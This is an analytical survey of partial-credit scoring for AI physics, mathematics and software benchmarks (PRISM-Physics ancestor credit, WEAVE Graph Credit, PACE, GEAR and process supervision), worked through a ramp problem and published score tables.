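If every solution that passes gets full credit, as in *PHYRD*'s score on parts, g₁ is 1 and the result cannot be lower than a. In StepSTEM, Gemini 3.1 Pro's process score averaged only 42.86 when its answer was correct and 35.33 when it was wrong, for an overall score of about 38, slightly below its accuracy. The gap between accuracy and process score was much larger on the 30 mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-122B answered 76.67% of them correctly but had a process score of 40.53, because the marker took more credit from its correct solutions than it gave to its incorrect ones.

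A graded score may also include things other than correctness. PhysMent, the benchmark developed by Chan and colleagues, has no written derivations to mark. Models carry out experiments in a physics simulator to answer questions such as which of several spheres is hollow. A numerical answer normally has to be within 5% of the true value. The team also calculates a Final Score from six components:

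- correctness, 40%
- efficiency, or how early the model answers, 15%
- the share of its numerical statements that come from the simulator, 15%
- the share of its commands that work, 10%
- variety of wording, 10%
- accuracy on held-out categories of problem, 10%.

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5 by 4.8 points on strict accuracy (50.0% to 45.2%), but by 14.1 points on the Final Score (64.1 to 50.0). Strict accuracy has a weight of 40%, so it explains only 1.9 of those 14.1 points. GLM-5 was slightly better at basing its statements on the simulator, and both models' commands always worked, so neither measure explains GPT-5.5's larger lead. The rest must come from efficiency, wording and the held-out categories, or from the graded version of correctness that Chan and colleagues also use. Claude Opus 4.7 moves even further, from sixth of seven on accuracy to second on the Final Score.

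Efficiency is the most questionable component, because it rewards a model for answering early even if the answer is wrong. In one case, a model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide. It read the existing angle of the slope and answered after two of its five rounds, without doing the experiment. Its efficiency score was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, worth 9 points out of 100. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can penalize a model for checking a correct answer, and they recommend reporting it separately.

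The strict score can also be wrong, because the matching program could reject a correct object that the model called "2" instead of "object_2". Chan and colleagues wrote four rules for recognizing such cases and changed 150 failures to passes. That was about 5% of all attempts, since seven models each attempted 105 tasks with four different limits on the number of rounds. The gap in strict accuracy between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 was roughly the same size.

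## PRISM-Physics: prefix credit, and credit for prerequisites only

Step matching scores a solution against the reference's own steps, while the judges in PhysElite disregard the reference. PRISM-Physics, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, falls between the two. Its program compares a solution's formulas with those in a reference solution. Under a rule called ancestor credit, when a formula matches, the program also credits its ancestors, the formulas that lead to it.

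PRISM-Physics rejects step matching because it misses correct results reached by other derivations, and prefix credit because it overestimates performance by "indiscriminately assigning credit to all prior steps" after a single match. The paper gives these reasons in one sentence, without an example or a count of how often either fault occurs.

### Following the arrows

The method needs a dependency graph of the reference solution. Each node is a formula, and an arrow runs from one formula to another if the second follows from the first. The arrows never form a loop, so this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Zhao and colleagues add two conditions: the graph should leave out routine algebra, and every formula in it must lead, by some path of arrows, to a final answer.

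Let F be the set of all reference formulas and M the set that the submission matches. Anc(M) contains every other formula from which a path of arrows leads to a member of M. The score is

|M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|,

that is, the number of matched formulas and ancestors divided by the number of formulas in the reference.

In the ramp problem, the acceleration (F1) and the equation v² = 2aL (F2) lead to the speed at the bottom (F3). The speed, the equation for the fall (F4) and d = vt (F5) lead to the answer (F6):

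```
F1 ──┐
     ├──> F3 ──┐
F2 ──┘         │
F4 ────────────┼──> F6
F5 ────────────┘
```

| Solution | Formulas matched | Step matching | Ancestor credit | Prefix credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | F5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Missing friction | F2, F4, F5 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| Other route | F3, F6 | 2/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Other route, unfinished | F3 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Cancelling errors | F1, F5, F6 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

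Ancestor credit corrects the worst score in each of the older columns. No arrow leads into d = vt, so "bare formula" earns credit only for the one formula it contains. "Other route" gets full marks because every formula is an ancestor of the answer. Zhao and colleagues justify ancestor credit by saying that the ancestors are logically required to derive the matched formula. "Other route" never needed F1 or F2, so this justification doesn't hold for it, although its score is fair.

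The unfinished version scores lower, at 3/6, because its last line, H = gd²/(2v²), still matches no reference formula and gets no credit. A student who wrote F4 and F5 separately and stopped at the same point would score 5/6.

"Missing friction" also scores 3/6, but the rule is harsh in a different way here. Ancestor credit has no follow-through, so a student who gets a formula wrong usually also loses the marks for every formula derived from it. The single mistake in F1 loses the marks for F1, F3 and F6, whereas a slip in F6 alone would have lost one mark.

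"Cancelling errors" gets full marks, including credit for F2 and F4, which the student got wrong. This is deliberate, since the instructions for building the graphs require that a student with a correct final answer receive the full score for that question. Ancestor credit therefore gives full marks to every flawed solution that final-answer matching accepts.

#### When an arrow changes the score

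The correction to the "bare formula" score depends on how the annotator draws the graph. Calculating d from d = vt requires v and t, so an annotator might reasonably add arrows from F3 and F4 into F5. F5 would then have four ancestors, the scores for "bare formula" and "missing friction" would both return to 5/6, and all five scores would match those under prefix credit.

The annotation instructions define a dependency as an earlier formula without which the later one cannot be derived. By that test, d = vt needs no incoming arrows, since it holds for any object moving at constant speed. In a sample graph from the paper, the general formula for total charge, Q = ∫ρ dV, likewise has no incoming arrows, although the student has to know the charge density ρ to use it. The paper does not report how consistently annotators apply the test.

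The example also shows how the three rules are related. Every matched formula earns credit under ancestor credit, and every ancestor comes earlier in the reference than the formula it supports. If a submission matches m of n formulas and the last match is the k-th, then

m/n ≤ ancestor credit ≤ k/n.

Ancestor credit is never lower than step-matching credit or higher than prefix credit. If the reference solution is a single chain, with each formula following from the one before it, ancestor credit and prefix credit are identical.

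Zhao and colleagues' difficulty rating includes a number that would help show how often this happens. They divide each graph into layers and add up the logarithms of the layers' widths. A single chain has a width of 1 throughout, so its total is zero. The ramp graph has four formulas with no incoming arrows, followed by F3 and then F6, so its total is ln 4, or about 1.39. They use these totals to sort problems into easy, medium and hard, but do not report how many are zero.

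### Who draws the graphs

Most of the problems come from *Major American Universities Ph.D. Qualifying Questions and Solutions*, which students also use to train for advanced physics competitions. A language model rewrites each problem and solution in three stages. It standardises the formulas, then defines every variable and the form of the answer, and finally selects the "core formulas" and lists what each one depends on. Another model call checks each stage and sends failures back. The resulting dependency graphs must also pass rule-based tests, such as that no formula depends on a later one.

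The rewriting can remove errors. In a problem about a leaking bucket, the scanned solution had T where the question had τ, and a multiplication dot in place of a minus sign, and the rewritten version corrects both. But the checks can miss errors, as the one complete sample in the paper shows.

That question gives an electric field of strength A e^(−br)/r pointing away from the origin. Part (a) asks for the charge density that produces it, and part (b) asks for the total charge Q. The grading standard has 24 formulas, the last of which is Q = 0. All the others lead to it, so a student who writes only "Q = 0" gets 24/24, including full credit for a blank part (a). The formatting instruction for part (b) also reveals the answer ("Your final answer should be Q=0"), although the prompt for that stage forbids hints.

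The graph also contradicts itself. Formula 10 gives the divergence of the field, a measure of how much it spreads out from each point, as

A e^(−br)/r² − Ab e^(−br)/r,

which is right for the field in the question at any point away from the origin. Formula 12 replaces this with −Ab e^(−br)/r² plus a term for a point charge at the origin. That would be right for a field of A e^(−br)/r², so the question has probably lost an exponent. A student who answers part (a) correctly as printed, and stops there, matches formulas up to the tenth but not the reference's charge density, and scores about 10/24 instead of 13/24. A student who goes on to part (b) gets full marks, because the total charge is zero for either field.

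Other entries weaken the claim that each formula is a key step. Formula 2 is the field given in the question, so a student can earn credit by copying it. The integral of dφ from 0 to 2π, which equals 2π, carries the same weight as Gauss's law, the physical principle behind the whole solution. Formula 17 has nothing to the left of its equals sign, so a program that solves equations probably cannot match it.

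The sample shows that ancestor credit can hide such faults, because a match near the end earns credit for everything before it, including reference formulas that are false or unreadable. One sample is too few to estimate how common these faults are.

### How the program decides that two formulas match

The program compares every formula in the submission with every formula in the graph, using the random-value test described in the first section.

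The program chooses a new unknown at random in each trial because solving for only one unknown can miss a difference. Zhao and colleagues give the example of x = A₀ + A₁t²δ and x = A₀ + 2A₁t²δ, where δ is about 10⁻⁸. The doubled term is too small to detect when the program solves for x, but the difference is obvious when it solves for t or A₁. Ten trials reduce the chance of a false match in this case from about a half to about one in a thousand.

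The random values are all positive, which suits most physical quantities. For example, Kepler's third law can be written as T = 2π√(a³/GM) or T = 2πa√(a/GM), and the two forms agree only if the size of the orbit, a, is positive.

The published procedure may still reject a common variation because it requires both equations to have the same number of solutions. When v is the unknown, v² = 2aL has a positive and a negative solution, while v = √(2aL) has only the positive one. The paper does not mention discarding negative solutions. If the program keeps them, it will accept this pair only if none of its ten trials solves for v, and the probability of that is about 2% with three variables.

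The paper's list of failures includes the misread notation and context-dependent equivalences mentioned earlier, as well as answers in words, which a program that compares symbols cannot mark. The solver loses marks in all three cases. Zhao and colleagues plan to address them with a context-aware checker, a small language model for answers in words, and gradual extensions to the list of symbols.

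The number of marks a solver loses when the program cannot read a formula depends on the route. If a later match depends on the unread formula, the solver loses nothing. But if the program cannot read the last line of "other route", the score falls from 6/6 to 3/6, while a student who wrote out F1 to F6 would still have 5/6. Reading failures therefore lose the most marks for the solutions that ancestor credit was meant to help. The audit by Ansari and colleagues covered only final answers, so it did not measure how many step marks solvers lose this way.

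### The two theorems

Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove "the optimality of the DAG representation and the corresponding scoring policy". The two proofs take up half a page.

They begin with the idea of justification. A set of formulas X justifies a formula B if, once the submission matches everything in X, B is automatically warranted and writing it down would bring the student no closer to the answer. A minimal justifier is such a set with nothing to spare. The argument then makes two assumptions:

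- Every minimal justifier consists of a single formula. The paper writes A ≺ B when A on its own justifies B.
- If A ≺ B, then A comes earlier in the reference solution.

The first theorem is that, for a fixed list of formulas, the justification relations that satisfy these assumptions correspond one to one with the graphs whose arrows all point from earlier formulas to later ones.

The second theorem concerns scoring policies. A policy S takes the matched set M and returns the set of formulas that earn credit, S(M). The paper calls it admissible if

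1. S(M) contains every matched formula,
2. whenever B earns credit and A ≺ B, A earns credit too, and
3. S(M) contains nothing outside M ∪ Anc(M).

The theorem says that every admissible policy gives S(M) = M ∪ Anc(M), which is ancestor credit.

#### Which way justification runs

The definition contradicts the explanation that follows it. Under the definition, F1 ≺ F3 means that matching F1 justifies F3. Under the explanation, A is a prerequisite of B and awarding B means awarding A, so matching F3 would justify F1. Condition 2 is consistent with the explanation.

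If the program followed the definition, each matched formula would also earn credit for the later formulas that depend on it. "Missing friction" matches F2, F4 and F5, so it would also earn F3 and F6 and score 5/6, including a mark for a correct answer that the student never reached. The published algorithm instead gives credit for each matched formula's prerequisites, as the remark describes. Swapping A and B in the definition, and reversing the corresponding arrows in the first theorem, removes the contradiction without changing any scores.

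#### What the theorems establish

With that correction, the first theorem is true but has little content. Once every justifier is a single formula, the relation is a list of pairs, and a graph is another way to represent that list. The proof only converts between the two representations. It cannot show that an annotator has found the right pairs, which is the weak point in the "bare formula" case.

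The graph is also not quite the "minimal encoding" that the paper describes. If F6 justifies F3 and F3 justifies F1, then F6 surely justifies F1 by itself. That makes F6 a minimal justifier of F1, so the theorem's graph needs a direct arrow between them, but the model's annotation instructions exclude such shortcuts. Including the shortcut doesn't change the scores, so the difference affects only the claim that the representation contains nothing redundant.

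The assumption about single formulas excludes some ordinary reasoning. Suppose a student writes F1, F2, F4 and F5 and stops. F3 is only F1 substituted into F2, so the two together arguably justify it, though neither does alone. Ancestor credit gives this student 4/6. An examiner might give 5/6, or might want to see the substitution. But if groups of formulas could justify others, the rule would need some limit, because F3, F4 and F5 together imply the answer, and the student would get full marks for an unfinished solution.

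The second theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions. The first two require a policy to credit the matched formulas and all their ancestors, and the third rules out crediting anything else. The conditions also show how the rejected rules differ. Step matching satisfies conditions 1 and 3 but breaks condition 2, because it ignores ancestors. Prefix credit satisfies conditions 1 and 2 and can break only condition 3. But a supporter of prefix credit would reject condition 3, perhaps on the ground that competent solvers leave out many correct steps, and the theorem can't answer that objection because it assumes the condition.

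Neither theorem involves error, human marks or fairness, which one would expect in a proof that a marking method is optimal. The score counts every formula equally, but the theorems don't require this. A rule that gave Gauss's law ten times the weight of a trivial integral would satisfy the same conditions.

### What the scores look like

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best text-only results, earning credit for 29.4% of final answers and 54.1% of steps. The scoring rule gives full step credit for a correct final answer, so a model's step score should not fall below its final-answer score, and any excess comes from solutions whose final answers the program rejected. If a is the share of accepted final answers and s is the overall step score, the rejected solutions must have an average step score of (s − a)/(1 − a).

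| Model | Final answers | Steps | Implied average for rejected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 29.36% | 54.13% | 35% |
| Grok-4 | 23.34% | 47.29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.99% | 41.19% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.14% | 27.11% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.66% | 21.32% | 12% |

GPT-4o-mini scores slightly lower than GPT-OSS-120B on final answers but almost six points higher on steps. This is surprising because GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before replying. It may state fewer intermediate formulas in its reply, or its long reasoning could reach the limit of 8,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per response before it writes its solution. The paper does not investigate either explanation. It is also inconsistent about which model got the higher step score, because a bar chart attributes GPT-4o-mini's two scores to GPT-4.1.

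GPT-5's final-answer score falls from 37.8% on the easy set to 22.0% on the hard one, while its step score falls only from 58.4% to 50.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that final-answer scoring "severely underestimates reasoning ability". Their figures are compatible with that, but the step score also includes credit for formulas that the model never wrote, and perhaps for some that it copied from the question. The paper does not report how much of each step score comes from formulas the program matched directly and how much from the ancestors it then added.

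One of the paper's examples shows the value of partial credit. The question asks for the largest n at which a circular orbit is stable when the force is proportional to 1/rⁿ. The model correctly derived the stability condition, n < 3, but then gave 3 as the answer, although the orbit is not stable at exactly 3. Final-answer matching gives this solution zero, while a marker who follows the derivation would take off a mark or so. The question is partly at fault, because no largest n exists. The reference answer, "ans = n < 3", is also not an equation that the published check could solve.

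### Agreement with human markers

To compare their method with others, Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, ten from each of seven areas of physics. Two people marked each solution independently, and a third settled large differences. The markers were apparently involved in the project, since the paper's appendix on annotators describes its student co-authors, most of whom had competed in physics olympiads.

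The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is based on whether the method and the people put each pair of solutions in the same order. The number of pairs in the opposite order is subtracted from the number in the same order, and the result is adjusted for ties and scaled to run from −1 to 1. Without ties, a value of 0.346 would mean the same order for about 67% of pairs and the opposite order for 33%.

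| Method | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics, with ancestor credit | 0.346 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong only | 0.294 |
| PSAS-S | 0.213 |

All three values are low. The paper does not report how well the two human markers agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much higher a method could go. It reports that each value differs significantly from zero but does not test whether the values differ from one another. The p-values for the top two methods imply standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.11, so a lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

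The LLM judge was also at a disadvantage because it could only mark solutions right or wrong. This leaves many solutions tied, and tau-b's adjustment for ties does not fully make up for it. If a share p of the solutions pass and the human scores are all different, the highest tau-b such a judge can reach is about √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.71 when half of them pass and less otherwise. An LLM judge that could give partial marks would have been a fairer comparison.

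Zhao and colleagues never compared step matching or prefix credit, the two rules the paper argues against, with the human marks. PSAS-S, the step scorer from PhysReason, is no substitute, because it uses a language model and differs from PRISM-Physics in much more than the lack of a graph. Its lower value could come from worse matching. Calculating all three scores from the program's matches for the same 70 solutions would show what the graph adds, and would require no new marking.

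Even then, tau-b could not show whether prefix credit scores solutions too high, because adding ten percentage points to every score would leave tau-b unchanged. Measuring an overestimate requires comparing the average score with the average human mark, and the paper does not report that comparison for any method.

### Since PRISM-Physics

No published study appears to have measured how much prefix credit differs from human marks. Researchers working on the same problem have mostly changed the method instead. Xu and colleagues, for instance, stopped comparing solutions with a reference and graded the model's own steps.

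*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) also uses a graph, but builds it from the submitted mathematical solution. Each step becomes a node, with arrows from the earlier steps it uses. A solution is "logically closed" if every step except the last is used in a later one. A closed solution with the right answer counts as perfect reasoning.

In one of their examples, the task is to count the whole numbers k from −300 to 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one solution. The answer is 300. A response that first claims the equation has two solutions for every k, then drops the claim and reaches 300, does not count as perfect because it has an unused step, though final-answer matching would accept it.

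This removes the dependence on someone else's route. "Other route" passes because the student uses every line. "Cancelling errors" also passes under the definition alone, because both false equations contribute to the correct answer and the definition doesn't require steps to be true. The other three ramp solutions fail because none reaches 1.2 m. The test therefore agrees with final-answer matching on all five.

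Human markers can check what these programs accept without checking. In the olympiad project described in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, some of the system's methods were very different from those in the official solution. The markers gave full points if an expert could verify the work without filling any gaps. In "other route", they would have to accept the energy argument before giving credit for the speed, whereas ancestor credit relies on the formula that the argument produces.

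The arrows can also be used to withhold marks. *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write software, has a prerequisite cap that removes the marks a piece of work earns while something it depends on is unfinished. It calls these marks "phantom credit".

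## Scores that withhold credit until the prerequisites are met

*WEAVE* is one of three scoring systems published in 2026 that withhold marks from work whose prerequisites are unfinished. The other two mark research proofs and chatbot answers. The three differ mainly in how many marks they withhold.

### Graph Credit and phantom credit

*WEAVE* builds its tasks from the pull requests, or packages of related edits, that programmers made to real software projects. Each task removes two to eight related pull requests from the finished software and requires an AI system to restore the missing behaviour from a single description. The system has no access to the original pull requests or the graph that links them.

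The project's own tests measure progress. To match tests to parts of the task, the builders remove one pull request at a time and rerun the tests. If a test fails after exactly one removal, it is assigned to the pull request that was removed. This method assigns about 73% of the tests on average. The rest count toward whether the whole task is solved, but do not affect the partial score.

Let ℓᵥ be the share of its own tests that part v passes. The credit for that part is

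cᵥ = min(ℓᵥ, the lowest credit among the parts that v directly depends on),

and a part with no prerequisites has cᵥ = ℓᵥ. The score, called Graph Credit, is the average of cᵥ over all the parts. Since the same cap applies to each prerequisite, a failure at the start of a chain lowers the credit of everything after it.

One example task has four parts, each dependent on the one before: adding a column to a database, making the program's data model use it, including it in the program's replies to other software, and checking it on a web page. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the last two parts, but passed all seven of their tests because the tests used a stand-in for the database. It passed 7 of the 12 tests overall, or 58.3%, but its Graph Credit was 0.

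The cap lowers the score less when the prerequisite is partly done. In another task, GLM-5.2 passed 4 of 6 tests on a shared module, 5 of 6 on one part that uses it, and 2 of 6 on another. The cap lowers the 5/6 to 4/6 and leaves the 2/6 unchanged, so the score falls from 61.1% to 55.6%.

*WEAVE* defines phantom credit as the share of tests passed minus Graph Credit. Across eight models, each run with two sets of tools, it averaged 10.5 percentage points and ranged from 7.2 to 16.8. It exceeded 30 points in 8% of individual runs.

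Some of the published results contradict the definitions, so these figures need checking. Claude Opus 4.6 with one set of tools is listed as fully solving 30.3% of the tasks, but its average Graph Credit is listed as 15.8%. A fully solved task passes every test and has a Graph Credit of 1, so average Graph Credit cannot be lower than the share of tasks fully solved. It is lower in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and tools.

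The dependency arrows may also be wrong. A program looks for pull requests that changed the same functions, settings or other specific entries, and treats the later one as depending on the earlier. When experts labelled such pairs in 30 projects, only 19 of the program's 50 strongest links were true dependencies. A false link makes the cap withhold credit from working code that didn't depend on the missing part, so some of the credit labelled phantom may have been earned.

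### A softer cap for research proofs

In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on proving 51 published results in applied mathematics. PACE is also the name of the team's own proving system. Each result has a marking scheme of 6 to 17 checkpoints, each with one central claim and two supporting claims. GPT-6 Astra grades every claim from 0 (no derivation) to 4 (a complete and correct derivation). A 3 means a minor gap, and a 2 means that a necessary link is unproved.

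A program then adjusts the grades. A claim that depends on one graded below 3 can get at most 2. If the lowest grade among a claim's prerequisites is 3, the claim can get at most 3. The adjusted grades make up a Proof Score out of 100, after deductions of 3, 10 or 30 points for any gaps the grades do not already reflect.

A later claim therefore loses at most half its marks when a prerequisite is missing, whereas under Graph Credit it would lose them all. The loss doesn't grow along a chain, because a claim capped at 2 caps the next claim at 2 as well.

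Even this softer cap could lower the score of a valid proof that doesn't use the expected claims, so Miao and colleagues added a separate verdict on whether the submission proves the theorem. Suppose the reference proof goes from A to B to C. A submission that establishes D and derives C from it is complete if both steps are sound, although it never mentions B. The reviewer checks that the argument reaches the required conclusion, uses only permitted assumptions and justifies all of its own inferences. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) similarly uses one score for the work done in physics research and a separate verdict on how fully that work answers the question. Different valid routes can satisfy the verdict.

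Proof Score and the number of complete proofs can rank systems differently. The QED system had a higher Proof Score than a model simply told to check its own work (62.22 versus 60.87), but it completed fewer proofs (9 versus 14). PACE led on both measures, with a Proof Score of 75.16 and 20 complete proofs.

It is less clear whether the separate verdict credited any unusual proofs that the Proof Score had marked down. For each of the six systems tested, the number of complete proofs equals the number of perfect Proof Scores, with 87 of each in total. If the same submissions account for both totals, no complete proof lost marks for its route. The marking scheme already allows alternative derivations of individual claims, which may have been enough for these theorems. The reviewer also had the reference proof and the list of claims, which may have made it less likely to accept a proof that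 ignored them.

### False credit in training

Many chatbot questions have no single correct answer, so developers often train models with marking schemes instead. An LLM judge scores each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this sum can include marks that make no sense without other marks. A criterion can add a reward or a penalty even when the condition that would justify it is absent, which they call false credit propagation.

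Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of the criteria before training, using three kinds of link:

- Weak prerequisite: advice to use warm compresses makes more sense if the answer has suggested a muscle strain, but has some value without it. If the earlier criterion fails, the later one keeps 60% of its score.
- Strong prerequisite: the conclusion that low potassium is unlikely to be the cause depends on recognizing that the patient's potassium level is normal. The later criterion keeps 20%.
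- Activation: a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the patient is pregnant. Otherwise it keeps nothing.

The judge's scores are not simply pass or fail, so GEAR treats them as probabilities. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, its adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × the product, over its prerequisites j, of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ],

where λ is 0.6, 0.2 or 0 according to the link. For example, a criterion scored 0.9 with a strong prerequisite at 0.5 becomes 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

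Lv and colleagues trained two small models on medical, writing and legal questions, changing only the way the scores were combined.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Zero credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The scores are averages over the three subjects, and a larger judge that was not involved in training assigned them. People who compared 250 pairs of answers also preferred GEAR's 72.9% of the time when they had a preference. Part of the benefit came from making the conditions explicit. When the team wrote them into each criterion and used the plain sum, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

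The strict rule did worse than ignoring the graph. Lv and colleagues suggest that it throws away valid credit when the judge is wrong about a prerequisite. In 300 cases labelled by people, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit whose conditions were met, compared with 65% for GEAR. *WEAVE*, by contrast, reports that a strict cap helped in training. A small model fully solved 12.7% of the tasks when the reward included Graph Credit and 11.0% when it did not. The results may differ because software tests are more reliable than an LLM judge.

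Designers still disagree about how strictly to penalize failed prerequisites. *Interlock* (2026), which scores long tasks done by AI agents, gives no credit for a criterion if any of its prerequisites fails. *SVGFaith* (2026), which compares computer-generated drawings with their descriptions, reduces a criterion's credit by at most half for each failed prerequisite.

### The cap on the ramp problem

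In the ramp problem's dependency graph, only the speed at the bottom (F3) and the answer (F6) have prerequisites. The "full cap" column below gives a matched formula no credit if a prerequisite is unmatched, as Graph Credit would. The "half cap" column gives it half credit in that case, as in the PACE scheme. The last column applies the separate verdict.

| Solution | Step matching | Full cap | Half cap | Complete and sound? |
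|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | No |
| Missing friction | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | No |
| Other route | 2/6 | 0 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Other route, unfinished | 1/6 | 0 | 0.5/6 | No |
| Cancelling errors | 3/6 | 2/6 | 2.5/6 | No |

The full cap lowers the score of "cancelling errors", which gets full marks under ancestor credit. The student's answer is right, but F3 is missing, so F6 earns nothing and only F1 and F5 count. The scores of "bare formula" and "missing friction" don't change because the formulas they match have no prerequisites.

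"Other route" gets zero, although it is the only solution that is both complete and correct. It matches F3 and F6 but gets no credit for them, because both depend on formulas that the student had no reason to write. A student who writes d = vt and guesses gets more. The half cap only raises "other route" to the same score as "bare formula". Under GEAR's formula, "other route" would still score lower, at about 0.10 compared with 0.17 for "bare formula", even if every link were a weak prerequisite.

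A cap can only remove marks, so it never improves on step matching for a student whose method differs from the reference. The verdict in the last column does improve on it, but someone has to read the argument to reach that verdict.

### Why the cap suits software better

A software test usually checks whether a part works, not how the programmer wrote it. Suppose the ramp problem asked for a program that reports the speed at the bottom and the landing distance, with a test for each and an arrow from the first to the second. A program based on "other route" would pass both tests and score 2/2. One based on "cancelling errors" would get the distance right but the speed wrong. It would score 1/2 without the cap and 0/2 with it, so here the cap lowers only the flawed program's score.

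This works because the task asks for both results. A third test, for the acceleration, would bring the problem back, because the energy method never calculates it. *WEAVE* mostly avoids this because the description covers the aims of all the pull requests, so any part missing from a solution is usually work the task asked for. But its tests come from the original projects, whose programmers wrote them with their own solution in mind.

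Such tests can reject valid alternative solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of them. For the paper's own 100 tasks, engineers wrote new tests that use only the software's public functions. In 35 of the tasks, the tests also had to accept a different valid solution before release. If a change lacks an essential property, its score is capped at a limit such as 0.60, so the programmer still gets credit for the rest.

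### Skipped steps and wrong steps

When a formula goes unmatched in a written derivation, ancestor credit treats it as known to the student and the cap treats it as unknown. Each is right about some students. Suppose a sixth student writes F1, d = vt and the correct answer, having worked out everything else mentally. This script matches F1, F5 and F6, as "cancelling errors" does. Ancestor credit gives both students 6/6 and the full cap gives both 2/6. No rule that uses only the graph and the list of matches can separate the two students, because these inputs are the same for both.

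"Cancelling errors" differs from the sixth student's submission in the lines that matched nothing. It contains v² = aL and H = ¼gt², which are false, while the sixth student left those steps out. A marker has to read the submissions to see this, and to see that the unmatched lines in "other route" are sound.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to label each step of a solution as correct, wrong in its calculation, wrong in its logic, or wrong only because it builds on an earlier mistake. In "missing friction", the acceleration would be the student's own error, and the speed and distance would be inherited errors, which an examiner could mark with follow-through. Both false equations in "cancelling errors" would be the student's own errors, and "other route" would have no errors.

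## Process supervision: labelling steps up to the first error

Under first-error credit, markers read the student's steps in order and stop at the first wrong one, so they don't have to label the steps after it. If the k-th of n steps is the first wrong one, the score is (k − 1)/n. A solution with no wrong steps scores 1.

Like prefix credit, this rule rewards the opening of a solution, but it counts only steps that the student wrote and the marker accepted.

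| Solution | Steps written | First wrong step | First-error credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | 2 | 2nd | 1/2 |
| Missing friction | 6 | 1st | 0 |
| Other route | 3 | none | 1 |
| Other route, unfinished | 2 | none | 1 |
| Cancelling errors | 5 | 2nd | 1/5 |

"Other route" gets full marks without a second reference solution, and "cancelling errors" gets one of the lowest scores that any rule gives it. The rule works less well on the other three. "Missing friction" goes wrong in its first line, so the five sensible lines after it get no credit, and the student scores less than one who wrote d = vt and guessed. An examiner using follow-through might give the same script 5/6. The mark also depends on which part of the problem the student tackles first, as it does with PhysReason's scorer.

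The rule also gives too much credit to solutions that stop early. The unfinished version of "other route" scores the same as the finished one, and a student who writes only H = ½gt² also scores 1. The guesser can raise the score from 1/2 to 3/4 by writing d = vt, v = d/t and t = d/v before the guess. The marker would need some idea of a complete solution to prevent this, as with PhysElite's step averages.

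### Two error rates on grade-school problems

Researchers developed this kind of labelling to train language models, not to mark students. Process supervision is feedback on individual steps, and outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers.

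The team trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, which is the false acceptance rate of final-answer matching. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and the team chose among them either by taking the most common answer or by scoring them with a second model.

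| How the model learned | How the team chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
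| Imitating worked solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods produced similar numbers of right answers, but the model rewarded only for its final answers more often reached them through bad reasoning. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

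The trace error figures are rough because raters often disagreed about the 200 solutions with correct final answers that they checked for each version. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a solution counted as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore too small to show that step labels make a better scorer.

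To collect the step labels, Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The team labelled every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

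### PRM800K and ProcessBench

In 2023, OpenAI released a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 human labels on the steps of a model's solutions to competition problems from MATH. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a new solution. OpenAI's process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems.

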